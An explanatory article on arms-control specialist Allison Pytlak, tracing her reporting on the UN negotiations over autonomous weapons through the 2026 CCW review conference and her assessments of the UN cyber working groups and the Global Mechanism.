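# Allison Pytlak on autonomous weapons talks and arms control

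## Who is Allison Pytlak, and which negotiations has she followed?

Allison Pytlak is a specialist in arms control and cybersecurity policy who directs the Cyber Program at the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, D.C. Before that she managed the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a feminist peace organisation. Much of her published work follows negotiations at the United Nations. Her two recurring subjects are the conduct of states in cyberspace and autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

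She wrote up what governments said in the negotiations while working for WILPF, which was trying to change what they said. Anyone who uses her reports as evidence has to allow for that. Another difficulty is that a published list of her work includes editorials that a colleague wrote.

### From landmines to cyber policy

Pytlak earned her first degree, in international relations, at the University of Toronto. In Peace is Sexy's interview *Allison Pytlak*, she recalled that she was unsure what to do next and volunteered with Mines Action Canada, the Canadian member of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Through Mines Action Canada, she attended a youth forum held alongside a diplomatic conference on the Mine Ban Treaty, where a Ugandan woman described losing a leg to a mine. She then interned with the international campaign in Geneva, and from then on worked almost entirely in disarmament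 and arms control campaigns.

By November 2012 she was campaign manager of the Control Arms Coalition, a global alliance of civil society groups that wanted a treaty on the arms trade. In an article for the news site PassBlue, Pytlak (2012) argued that treaties already covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but none covered the global trade in arms. States adopted the Arms Trade Treaty the following year. While at Control Arms, she also studied part-time for the master's degree she received from the City University of New York. Her graduate research dealt with cyber conflict between states, according to the Stimson Center's biography *Allison Pytlak*, so her interest in the subject predates her cyber posts.

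She then joined Reaching Critical Will, WILPF's disarmament programme, as a programme consultant. A biography from that period, the European Leadership Network's *Allison Pytlak*, also lists earlier work with Religions for Peace and an adjunct fellowship on cyber repression at the Niskanen Center. She later managed the WILPF programme. She has also served on the governing body of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017.

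Pytlak was a nonresident fellow at the Stimson Center before it announced a new Cyber Program under her, which would study how to deter malicious cyber activity and address the harm it causes, starting with international norms. The change probably came around the start of 2023. *Allison Pytlak*, a page from the Forum on the Arms Trade, a network of experts, dates the last WILPF report on autonomous weapons to 22 November 2022 and the first Stimson paper to 8 March 2023, though she could have written that paper while still a fellow. The Forum gives her title as programme lead. She is now senior fellow and director, and Singapore International Cyber Week's speaker biography, *Ms Allison Pytlak*, lists her current projects as accountability and deterrence in cyberspace, multilateral cyber policy and online scam operations.

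### The negotiating bodies

The talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty that prohibits or restricts particular weapons. The CCW is a general convention with five protocols, and states can add more, which made it a natural place to discuss a new kind of weapon. The Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* recounts that France, then chairing the CCW, proposed an informal meeting of experts on the subject, which ran for four days in May 2014.

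Since 2017 the work has been led by a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to any state that has joined the CCW. Laura Bruun traces the group's first years in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The group's original task was to explore and agree on possible recommendations. In 2019 states added the task of clarifying, and possibly developing, the rules that apply, and the group settled on eleven guiding principles. These include that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. The group has disagreed from the start about whether existing law is enough or whether states need new rules, binding or otherwise. In 2021 it met for 20 days, more than in any earlier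 year, but failed to agree on substantive recommendations for that December's review conference, which CCW members hold every five years to take stock of the treaty.

The GGE later received a three-year mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", with a report due at the next review conference in 2026, Laura Varella wrote for WILPF in *Time to Safeguard Humanity from Automated Harm* (2025). The agenda for the 2026 sessions, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, adds that the group should do this without prejudging the nature of the instrument. This left open whether the result would be a treaty or protocol legally binding on the states that join it, or something weaker. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025) described the end of 2026 as a critical juncture, because the mandate would expire around the time of the review conference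 and states would have to decide whether to extend, adapt or replace the existing mechanisms.

States also discuss autonomous weapons in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly committee on disarmament and international security, which Pytlak covered for years. According to SIPRI, the committee's 2023 debate led to the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The Forum lists Pytlak as co-author of five issues of the *First Committee Monitor* from October and November 2021 alone, and of the briefing books for 2021, 2022 and 2023.

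The cyber talks took place separately, in two successive open-ended working groups (OEWGs) open to every UN member state. The first ended in 2021 and the second in 2025, and a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, succeeded them in 2026. Pytlak monitored the talks for WILPF and pressed for civil society groups to be able to participate. She kept following them at the Stimson Center, whose *Emerging Technology* listing includes her assessment of the second group's final session.

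### Consensus and voting

The GGE can adopt a report only if no state objects, because its mandate requires it to conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus (United Nations, 2022). A single government can block any decision in the CCW, whereas the General Assembly and its First Committee can vote, so a majority can pass a resolution over the objections of a few.

The consensus rule also affects small matters. Ray Acheson (2021), in *The imperative of preventing autonomous violence*, reported for WILPF that Russia refused to allow meetings that were not fully in person for about the first year of the pandemic, and that the GGE had to replace a formal session in mid-2021 with informal online consultations. In November 2022, most states wanted the group to meet for 20 days the following year, but Russia insisted on ten, and the group got ten. Acheson (2022), in *Procedural tyranny continues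 at the CCW*, concluded that consensus in the CCW had become a veto and that states should take the subject to another forum.

The case against adopting a treaty by vote is that outvoted states can refuse to join, and the treaty would not bind them. The governments most reluctant to accept new rules include several that are developing the weapons. Italy raised a similar concern in 2022, when it warned that pursuing a binding instrument too early could put universal membership out of reach.

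Pytlak had already encountered this problem at Control Arms. After the first arms trade conference failed in 2012, she reported that some states and campaigners feared a "diplomatic Ground Hog Day", because the next conference would also work by consensus and could fail the same way. The General Assembly eventually adopted the treaty, and Acheson now cites it as a precedent for leaving a blocked forum.

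### How Reaching Critical Will covers a meeting

Reaching Critical Will sends people to the meetings, records what delegations say and publishes the results, usually in its bulletin on the CCW talks, the *CCW Report*. In 2021 it monitored four rounds of the GGE, one of them informal, along with the review conference and its preparatory committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2021 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*. The programme also takes part in the talks. WILPF's *Preventing the development of autonomous weapon systems* describes daily reports at each meeting, formal statements, events and work with other campaigners to persuade states to support a ban. WILPF is a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now usually called Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants to outlaw these weapons. Reaching Critical Will has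 sat on the coalition's steering committee.

The bulletin mixes these functions. *The urgent need to retain human control of weapon systems*, by Wareham (2017), opens the edition of 13 November 2017 with a campaign representative's appeal for a ban. The same edition includes an article by Mines Action Canada on open letters from AI researchers, a notice of new reports by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, and an advertisement for one of the campaign's briefings. The masthead lists Acheson as editor and carries a disclaimer that the views inside are not necessarily those of WILPF or the campaign. The campaign was still supplying editorials four years later, when Moyes (2021) wrote *Drawing bold moral lines against autonomy in weapon systems* on its behalf.

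Pytlak's own reports are closer to minutes, though they sometimes show her point of view. In *Autonomous weapons and questions of ethics, control, and accountability*, Acheson and Pytlak (2022) covered two days of online discussion, taking the topics in order and attributing each position to a named state. They included arguments that don't help their own side, such as the US claim that an autonomous weapon could keep logs that help investigators after an attack. But they wrote that South Korea "dismissed" ethical concerns and that the United States "purported", where other states argued or noted. They immediately followed the US argument that nobody considers existing target-selecting weapons unethical with their own reply, and they openly advocated binding rules in the conclusion.

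*Austria's conference on autonomous weapons offers bold support for a ban* (Acheson and Pytlak, 2021) summarises a two-day conference speaker by speaker. Many speakers wanted new law, but the summaries show a wider range of positions than "a ban" implies. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for instance, recommended prohibiting some autonomous weapons and limiting the use of others, and a Belgian message described growing agreement on a similar two-part approach.

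Comparison with an outside account gives some idea of how much the slant affects the reporting. In 2021 France and Germany proposed that states prohibit fully autonomous weapons and regulate partially autonomous ones. Bruun describes the proposal neutrally and adds that several delegations doubted anyone could regulate weapons by level of autonomy. In a July 2021 editorial, Acheson describes France's version of the distinction, then objects that it defines the prohibited category so narrowly that almost everything else remains permissible. The two accounts agree on the basic proposal but differ over what France and like-minded states were trying to achieve, which is where one would expect a campaigner's account to differ from a research institute's.

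Others have relied on these bulletins as a record. *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, published jointly by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch, took states' positions from UN audio files and in some cases from the *CCW Report* of 4 October 2021. Preferring the audio is sensible because the UN posts recordings of formal sessions. The one for 1 October 2021, the United Nations' *2021 Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on emerging technologies* (2021), lets a listener skip from speaker to speaker and check a disputed sentence in minutes. Informal sessions are harder to check. Acheson (2021) noted in *Disrupting denialism* that the GGE spent the last day of its August 2021 session mostly in informal discussions with no webcast. By late 2022, Russia had repeatedly blocked civil society from informal meetings that used to be open. The WILPF record is therefore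 likely to be least complete for private negotiations.

### Who wrote what

The Forum on the Arms Trade lists many whole editions of the *CCW Report* among Pytlak's publications, marking most of them with an asterisk for additional authors. Acheson alone signed the editorials in four of these editions, including *Constraining militarism and controlling weapons* (Acheson, 2021), so a listing doesn't necessarily mean that Pytlak wrote the editorial. The list omits a report she co-signed, *Building a foundation to protect humanity* (Varella and Pytlak, 2022), on the last of that year's informal discussions.

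| *CCW Report* edition | Date | Signed the editorial or main report | On the Forum's list for Pytlak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vol. 9 No. 1 | 13 July 2021 | Acheson | Yes, with additional authors |
| Vol. 9 No. 2 | 2 August 2021 | Moyes | No |
| Vol. 9 No. 4 | 14 August 2021 | Acheson | Yes, with additional authors |
| Vol. 9 No. 6 | 23 September 2021 | Acheson | Yes, with additional authors |
| Vol. 10 No. 4 | 3 June 2022 | Acheson and Pytlak | Yes, with additional authors |
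| Vol. 10 No. 5 | 30 June 2022 | Varella and Pytlak | No |
| Vol. 10 No. 11 | 22 November 2022 | Acheson | Yes, as if sole author |

Pytlak may have written articles in the editions that Acheson introduced, since each edition can contain several pieces, but an entry for a whole edition does not identify individual articles. It was Acheson who attacked "procedural tyranny" and who argued, in the July 2021 editorial, that autonomous weapons serve to protect the privileged and should give way to degrowth and demilitarisation. Pytlak may agree with some or all of this. She is credited, with a colleague, on the Austrian conference report and on each of the two June 2022 reports.

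She is more often the sole author when she writes on cyber policy. The Forum lists no co-author for her February 2021 paper on what cyber diplomats could learn from small arms control, her May 2022 paper on a UN programme of action for cybersecurity, or her August 2023 review for Stimson of the working group. Her signed reporting on autonomous weapons dates from 2021 and 2022. Varella has since taken over much of WILPF's coverage, and *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) covers the GGE's March 2026 session.

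## Why does she argue for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons?

Pytlak argues that states should adopt a treaty prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting others, to protect civilians and human dignity. She favors a treaty because legal commitments would constrain all countries equally. She made this case with co-authors in 2021 and 2022, usually in the introduction or conclusion of a report that otherwise recorded what other people said. The fullest versions are in two reports from June 2022, one with Ray Acheson on human control, ethics and accountability, and one with Laura Varella on risks and good practices.

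In *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*, Acheson (2022) reports that Russia blocked the GGE from working formally that March, and that the chair later arranged three informal virtual meetings to discuss the four proposals then under consideration.

### The rival proposals

A US-led group of six states wanted the GGE to adopt voluntary principles and good practices. According to Varella and Pytlak, the group's paper included twelve good practices on how people and machines should interact, eight of which came from documents the GGE had already adopted. It also listed measures against "unintended engagements", a term that covers mistaken attacks on civilians, harm to medical personnel and possible escalation. Britain proposed companion guidelines that, according to its submission to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2022), would preserve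 "space for the legitimate development of AI".

Argentina, the Philippines, Uruguay and others wanted a treaty. They first submitted a plan for reaching one, *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, and followed it in July with a text, *Draft Protocol VI* (2022). Seven European states proposed to the group (2022) that states commit to outlawing one category of weapon and regulating the rest.

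| Proposal, 2022 | Sponsors | What states would do |
|---|---|---|
| Principles and good practices | Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Follow voluntary practices when designing, testing and using the weapons |
| Guidance on international humanitarian law | United Kingdom | Follow guidelines for each stage of a weapon's life |
| Two-part framework | Finland, France, Germany, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden | Outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command; regulate other autonomous weapons |
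| Draft Protocol VI | Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Panama, Philippines, Sierra Leone, Uruguay | Join a binding protocol to the CCW |

The military powers took different positions. France had supported the US-led paper earlier in the year and then co-sponsored the European one. China told the June meeting that it favoured a new protocol to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, followed by work on how to regulate "acceptable" ones. How much the ban would restrict depends on what China counts as unacceptable.

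### Human control

Much of the discussion Acheson and Pytlak recorded on 1 and 3 June was about which terms to use. France preferred "human-machine interaction", which can occur at any stage of a weapon's life. Australia said one phrase could not cover all the control the law requires. China called "meaningful human control" an inspiring concept. Under this proposed standard, a person must understand and be able to limit what a weapon attacks, where and when. Chile and Mexico wanted to stop debating abstractions and list what control consists of.

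Switzerland then asked why a central paragraph of the US-led paper dealt with how states design weapons rather than how soldiers use them, since a weapon can become indiscriminate in the confusion of battle whatever its designers intended. The United States answered that anyone can misuse any weapon, and that the paragraph concerned weapons that are unlawful by nature. New Zealand asked whether the group could then state that such weapons are prohibited. The US-led paper already described weapons that no state could lawfully use, so this request would have changed its form more than its content. Argentina thought the whole subject was similar, with states largely agreeing about human control but differing over whether the rules should be binding.

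Stop Killer Robots, the campaign coalition, argued that states would only settle how much control to require once they began negotiating. India replied that negotiation does not make definitions easier. Later events partly support both. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that by 2025 most states had endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which the GGE's chair had introduced without treaty negotiations. But Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held that international humanitarian law already implicitly requires such control, while the United States regarded it as useful guidance rather than an existing legal duty. States had found common wording but still disagreed about its legal force, much as Argentina had said.

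### Whether ethics adds anything to existing law

Acheson and Pytlak observed that states opposed to a binding instrument also tended to be wary of discussing ethics. France, India, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States argued that international humanitarian law already contains the relevant ethics. Italy worried about introducing "immeasurable" components. Israel said that "inaccurate" ethical discussions could undermine the law and the protection of civilians.

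Austria, Ireland, the Philippines, Switzerland and the ICRC disagreed. Switzerland accepted that the law incorporates ethics, but said it does not yet cover the ethical implications of a weapon selecting and attacking targets without sufficient human control. For the Philippines, the idea that machines should not displace people in decisions to use force was more fundamental than any legal principle. The ICRC distinguished systems that target missiles from those that target people.

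This dispute matters most if the technology improves. Suppose a weapon could tell soldiers from civilians more reliably than a person can. Much of the objection to it disappears if existing law already covers the ethical concerns, but if it is wrong for a machine to select a human being as a target, the objection remains however accurate the machine becomes. Stop Killer Robots' proposal to ban machines that target people depends largely on the second view, and Acheson and Pytlak include human dignity among their reasons for prohibition. Japan objected that interpretations of ethics differ across values and cultures. The ICRC's answer was to translate ethics into specific limits, which states can accept for different reasons.

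### Who answers for an attack

Almost every delegation said that humans remain responsible for what these weapons do, but they disagreed over whether autonomy makes it harder to hold anyone to account. The United States said that accidents which kill civilians are "sometimes tragic and unavoidable" and do not necessarily violate the law. It conceded that the customary standard of care may be unclear for new technology, and proposed doctrine, procedures and training as the remedy. South Korea warned against an "excessive extension" of international law, because countries apply accountability differently.

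Stop Killer Robots replied that a person who activates such a weapon does not determine the specific target, or the location, timing, duration and extent of the force, so the result is difficult to attribute to that person. The ICRC recommended prohibiting weapons whose effects people cannot understand, predict or explain, including those in which machine learning controls targeting. Investigators can use system logs to learn what a weapon did, but a commander who could not have foreseen it may still not be at fault. Germany's position avoids this gap by holding that because humans are accountable, they must keep enough control to be fairly held responsible. Ireland asked why the US-led paper's safeguards for command responsibility could not become general prohibitions in a treaty.

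### Rules or good practices

At the end of June, the same disagreement came up over risk. The British group Article 36 argued that limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate should be legal rules, even if they are open-ended or applied case by case. The United States said that reducing accidents is a practical problem and that states should learn how to do it by studying good practice. Stop Killer Robots objected that each country would interpret voluntary principles in its own way and that nobody could enforce them.

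Several states saw no need to choose between voluntary measures and binding rules. The Philippines agreed with the voluntary measures in the US-led paper and suggested annexing them to a treaty. According to Reaching Critical Will, the Philippines had asked the chair earlier that year to "marry" the two proposals, with a binding instrument as the stated goal. Switzerland borrowed the US phrase "brick by brick" and called rules one brick among many.

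Acheson and Pytlak had concluded that the US-led group presented voluntary measures as the "only" practical way forward. "Only" overstates the US position as Pytlak and Varella recorded it a few weeks later. The United States accepted that good practices were not the whole solution, and said that they would help states work out what new standards to develop. Acheson and Pytlak's suspicion was still reasonable, because the United States was not committing itself to a later treaty. When Austria asked how the paper would connect to the GGE's future work, the United States spoke of laying a strong foundation.

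### Is it a matter of political will?

Acheson and Pytlak conclude that what is practical "is only determined by political will", and that the most heavily militarised states put their right to violence above the law. Varella and Pytlak end by asking whether states will choose to protect the interests of the most militarised states or to protect humanity.

The talks provide good support for the first claim. Drafting was not the main obstacle, since delegations kept finding language in the voluntary paper that they thought could go into a treaty. Seven European governments, several with large arms industries, were also prepared to outlaw a category of weapon.

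Militarisation only partly explains which governments lack the political will for a treaty. The GGE failed to adopt a substantive report in 2021 largely because of opposition from Russia and a few others, with SIPRI singling out India and Cuba. Cuba is not a leading military power, and by 2025 it was co-sponsoring a General Assembly resolution on these weapons. A government may also reject a treaty because it believes that autonomy will save lives or that its rivals would cheat. Saying that a treaty needs political will doesn't explain how its supporters could change such a government's mind, or what they should do if they can't. The GGE's chair raised this problem in June 2022 when he asked whether a good norm with few followers is better than a very bad one that everybody follows, a question that neither report's conclusion answers.

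### The case against a treaty

The United Kingdom called existing law on autonomous weapons sufficient, and the United States said that it had not yet seen a persuasive case for new law. Even supporters of new rules agree that existing law covers some of these weapons. At the 2021 Austrian conference that Acheson and Pytlak summarised, Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI said that an autonomous weapon is already unlawful if it is indiscriminate by nature or causes unnecessary suffering. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC said that the law already prohibits unpredictable weapons, but still wanted a treaty because new rules bring clarity, and cited blinding laser weapons as an example. The legal scholar Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan added that international humanitarian law does not explicitly require human control, although other rules imply it. Austria finds such a duty in the law and the United States does not,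 which is a reason to state it in a treaty.

The United States' argument about precision is harder to dismiss. It said that militaries have used autonomous functions for many years, and that proper use can make attacks more precise and reduce civilian casualties. Austria replied that autonomous weapons would generalise targeting decisions into a one-size-fits-all approach. Neither side gives figures in Varella and Pytlak's account, and both could be right about different weapons. An interceptor aimed at incoming missiles poses a different problem from a drone that searches for people who fit a profile. A two-part treaty could keep the interceptor legal under limits, so the precision argument is stronger against a total ban than against what most treaty supporters proposed.

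Making individual attacks more precise also doesn't reduce the risk of escalation. Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University Munich told the Austrian conference that people make mistakes, but they don't all make the same mistake at the same moment and at machine speed. He recalled that President Kennedy stalled for time during the Cuban missile crisis while military officials urged air strikes.

The United Kingdom also complained that the GGE had said much about the risks of AI and little about the risks of overregulation, which could prevent AI from helping armed forces apply the law. China made a related point about technology with both civilian and military uses, and the right of all states to technological progress. A narrower treaty would reduce the risk of overregulation, but states would still have to decide which systems it covers, and a poor choice could rule out a weapon that spares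 civilians.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that a treaty without the main military powers might have limited effect. SIPRI researchers raised it in an essay on moving the debate out of the CCW. A new forum might run into the same geopolitical constraints, and the GGE is one of the few places where major powers still discuss arms control. At the Austrian conference, the disarmament consultant Wanda Muñoz argued that talk without action benefits only those who want to produce the weapons, and that like-minded countries should start their own process if the CCW failed. Phil Twyford, then New Zealand's disarmament minister, warned that the economic and military interests behind the technology could grow strong enough to resist rules later. These are good reasons not to wait, but a treaty still might not restrain a state that doesn't join it.

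Voluntary commitments have the same weakness, however. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023, produce non-binding documents. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first document, but of the two, only the United States endorsed the second in 2024. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, reports that 85 states attended the third summit in February 2026 but only 40 had endorsed its document, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The decline has causes besides the text, including worse relations between governments, but making the document voluntary was not enough to keep the large powers in.

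In 2026 the SIPRI researcher Blanchard made a different criticism, objecting to a "ban or bust" mentality in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. Blanchard argued that governments privately weigh many options, including political declarations and guidance on existing law, and that the public contest over a treaty may hide points on which they agree. This criticism applies to the endings of the June 2022 reports, especially the choice between militarised states and humanity. It applies much less to the reporting, which describes many states looking for ways to combine options. Blanchard also allows that a more open debate might reveal further disagreements and make a common position harder to reach.

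### From the General Assembly to the November 2026 decision

The GGE's 2022 report discussed binding and non-binding options and recommended further work, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS concludes 2022 work*. That autumn, 70 states backed rules and measures "such as principles, good practices, limitations and constraints" in a joint statement at the General Assembly, which Stop Killer Robots published as *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems*. The wording was broad enough for supporters of binding or non-binding measures. In Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), campaigners complained that the CCW had not produced even voluntary commitments and called for another forum. The complaint was harsh, since the CCW had agreed eleven guiding principles, but these contained no new restrictions on the weapons.

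The General Assembly also took up the subject, but it did not replace the CCW talks in Geneva. Its 2024 resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, with 96 states taking part. They could discuss human rights, policing and the spread of the weapons to armed groups, which the CCW tends to leave out because it focuses on the law of armed conflict. Bruun and colleagues found that most of them still preferred the CCW as the main forum for the time being. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a third resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. It called on CCW members to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations". The United States, which had voted for the 2024 resolution, voted against this one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi.

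In September 2025, 42 CCW members declared in Geneva that they were ready to move towards negotiations, but did not specify whether the result should be binding. The GGE finished its three-year mandate on 5 September 2026. By then, according to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 full CCW members, a majority of the membership. The GGE's final report described the weapons, affirmed that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and included restrictions on systems that cannot comply. If this summary is exact, the United States joined a consensus accepting something close to the legal duty it had disputed in 2025.

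Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed much from the same report. It no longer mentioned ethical considerations, and it referred only to international humanitarian law rather than international law as a whole. It dropped references to predictability and explainability, although the ICRC had made these central to its proposed prohibitions. It also dropped references to design and development, the stages the US-led paper had focused on in 2022.

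The CCW's review conference then ran from 16 November until after four in the morning on 21 November. Its 128 member states agreed to launch what the conference president, Julien Thöni, called "the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), Thöni told reporters that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "elaborate". He said the process should work out which weapons the law forbids and which ones states can regulate. This is the same two-part approach, but the decision doesn't settle whether the instrument will be binding.

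According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The 100 figure is higher than September's 76, perhaps because more states favour binding rules in principle than have called for negotiations to begin.

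Pytlak and her co-authors were right that political will would decide the matter, but under the consensus rule a majority's will is not enough. A diplomat who attended the talks said that the military powers had imposed "many obstacles" to a protocol, though it remained possible, according to an agency report published by Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Some observers and former military officials now say that states should be prepared to consider a process outside the current UN framework. This would free treaty supporters from the veto, but they would still have to deal with the powers that stay away.

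## What does she think UN cyber talks have achieved, and what should follow?

Pytlak thinks the UN cyber talks have kept rival governments negotiating and produced some useful tools, but have not stopped states from ignoring the rules they accepted. Her main remedy is cyber accountability, which means holding states responsible for cyber operations that break law or agreed norms. She doesn't call for a general treaty on cyberspace, though she wants a treaty on autonomous weapons.

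### What the second working group kept and what it cut

The second OEWG adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025, after four years of work. In an August 2025 assessment for the Stimson Center, Pytlak called the agreement a win in a tense year. She also found the final report much shorter and less ambitious than the first draft, because states had turned several planned decisions into topics for later debate.

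The group built on two earlier agreements. In 2013 a UN expert group on cybersecurity, separate from the GGE on autonomous weapons, agreed that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace. In 2015 a successor group set out the eleven voluntary cyber norms. The Stimson Center's *Advancing Accountability in Cyberspace* (2024) counts eight norms that encourage states to act, for example by helping a country under attack, and three that discourage actions such as attacking critical infrastructure. All UN member states have since endorsed both agreements.

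Pytlak describes three main losses from the 2025 report:

- **International law.** The first draft mentioned both proposals for a new treaty and the law of armed conflict. Some states wanted the treaty reference removed. To balance that, negotiators also took out language reaffirming that international law applies, and references to a Red Cross resolution that many states saw as a good basis for further work.
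- **A dedicated group on law.** Many countries wanted the new permanent body to include one. Others feared that it could become a vehicle for a treaty, and under the consensus rule their objection was enough.
- **A checklist for carrying out the norms.** Pytlak thinks states probably gave this up as part of a compromise over developing new norms. The Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN already has such a checklist.

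The 2013 agreement still stands, so the first loss did not change the law. But she considers the newest text weaker on this point than earlier ones, which helps any government that wants to reopen the question.

The gains she lists include a global directory of contact points that governments can use to reach each other about an incident, and eight voluntary confidence-building measures. She also notes that more than 35 states, and the African Union as a region, have published statements on how international law applies to their conduct in cyberspace. The working group encouraged these statements, but legal experts and other organisations also helped. Her assessment doesn't include figures on how often states use the directory. In the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), however, Zimbabwe called it one of the group's most practical achievements.

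She had reached a similar verdict on the first working group. In *A win for diplomacy*, Pytlak (2021) described applause across the UN conference rooms but warned that questions remained for "cyber peace". The agreement had not yet made cyberspace safer. Covering the same year for SIPRI in *Cyberspace and the malicious use of information and communications technology*, she recorded more malicious operations against food, energy and other critical infrastructure.

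### Why she doesn't want a general cyber treaty

Russia opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons but wants them for cyberspace. In her 2025 assessment, Pytlak groups it with Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Venezuela. She says these states question whether existing law applies to cyberspace as a way to advance a new treaty. They have also long challenged the relevance of humanitarian and human rights law. Their opponents want to apply existing law.

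In their conclusions to the Stimson Center report, Pytlak and her colleague James Siebens wrote that a universal cyber treaty was unlikely because of geopolitics and undesirable because it would have to cover too many different issues. They thought a framework convention could be ideal if conditions changed. Like the CCW, it would let states add protocols on particular problems over time.

A speaker from the Moscow State Institute of International Relations made a reasonable argument for a cyber treaty at the July 2026 session, saying that binding agreements would produce more lasting results than voluntary norms, according to the UN's automatic transcript. Campaigners make much the same argument about autonomous weapons, and Pytlak agrees with them there. In cyberspace, however, leading supporters of a treaty dispute law that already protects civilians, so negotiations could leave civilians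 with less protection. This is a good reason to avoid a general treaty, but a weaker reason to avoid a narrow one, such as a ban on attacking hospitals. Pytlak has not ruled out treaties. In *Beyond Denial* (2025), she and Siebens suggest that ratifying treaties and passing domestic laws may be states' most credible way to commit to red lines.

### From a programme of action to the Global Mechanism

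In 2020 a group of states proposed a compromise, a Cyber Programme of Action. A programme of action is a detailed political plan that states promise to carry out but that is not legally binding. *Programming action* (Pytlak 2021) drew lessons for the cyber programme from the UN's 2001 programme on small arms, which WILPF had followed for nearly two decades. Canada, one of about 60 sponsors of the cyber proposal, then commissioned Pytlak to write *Advancing a Global Cyber Programme of Action* (2022), available from the foundation ICT4Peace.

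The small arms programme was a mixed precedent. It led governments to create national commissions and pass laws, and it helped prepare the way for other agreements. But its first two biennial meetings and first review conference produced no substantive agreement. At later meetings, states fought over the wording of documents, and the last day of the 2018 conference ran for 18 hours. States also reported their progress irregularly.

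Pytlak concluded that the sponsors should decide the cyber programme's purpose before designing its meetings. She said they should write an ambitious text from the start, because states rarely amend such instruments later. She suggested beginning with a rough draft that turned existing UN language into instructions. For instance, a 2021 expert report contained several paragraphs on how to attribute an attack, and each step it recommended could become an action point. An ICT4Peace affiliate writing in Peace Magazine's *Walking the Walk* also called for a draft.

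By 2025 she thought the Global Mechanism's thematic groups fulfilled the programme's vision of more practical work. The groups look less successful when compared with her 2022 paper.

| Idea discussed in 2022 | What happened in the Global Mechanism |
|---|---|
| Technical meetings and working groups | States created two thematic groups, one on substantive issues and one on capacity-building |
| Regular follow-up and review | States will hold a plenary every year and a review conference every five years |
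| A text setting out actions for each norm | States did not adopt one in 2025, and dropped the proposed checklist |
| National reports that others analyse, possibly with peer review | Pytlak was still calling for concrete accountability mechanisms in August 2025 |

In 2022 Pytlak insisted that a programme of action is an instrument to carry out, not a place to meet. She offered a standing forum, like the UN's consultative process on oceans, as an alternative. By her definition, the Global Mechanism is closer to a forum, since negotiators kept more of the meetings than of the action plan.

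### What the Global Mechanism has done so far

At the first session, in March 2026, states elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair for 2026–2027. Russia did not oppose her but complained about how her candidacy was cleared in advance (Digital Watch, *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*, 2026). Iran and Russia also wanted changes to the proposed agenda. The session ended without agreement on the agenda or on who would help lead the thematic groups (Digital Watch, *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*). Global Partners Digital (2026) warned that if states treat consensus as unanimity, the new body could face the same frustrations as the working group.

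The first full plenary took place from 20 to 24 July. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (namib.online, 2026) reports that states discussed threats, norms, law, confidence-building and capacity-building, and that Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements. On the last day, Thailand asked for the capacity-building group to cover AI-related threats and help countries apply international law. Since there is no dedicated group on law, this would give states somewhere to work on it, though probably in less depth.

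The thematic groups are the part of the Mechanism closest to the programme of action. They are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, so they have not yet started work.

### Borrowing accountability from other fields

For the 2024 report, Stimson researchers reviewed more than 30 international problems and chose ten case studies that shared some of the difficulties of cyberspace, such as identifying culprits or dealing with many kinds of actors. Pytlak wrote one chapter alone and another with Shreya Lad.

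| Field and model | Chapter authors | What it could do in cyberspace |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional arms: Arms Trade Treaty and Wassenaar Arrangement | Pytlak | Regulate behaviour more than technology, and reward compliance |
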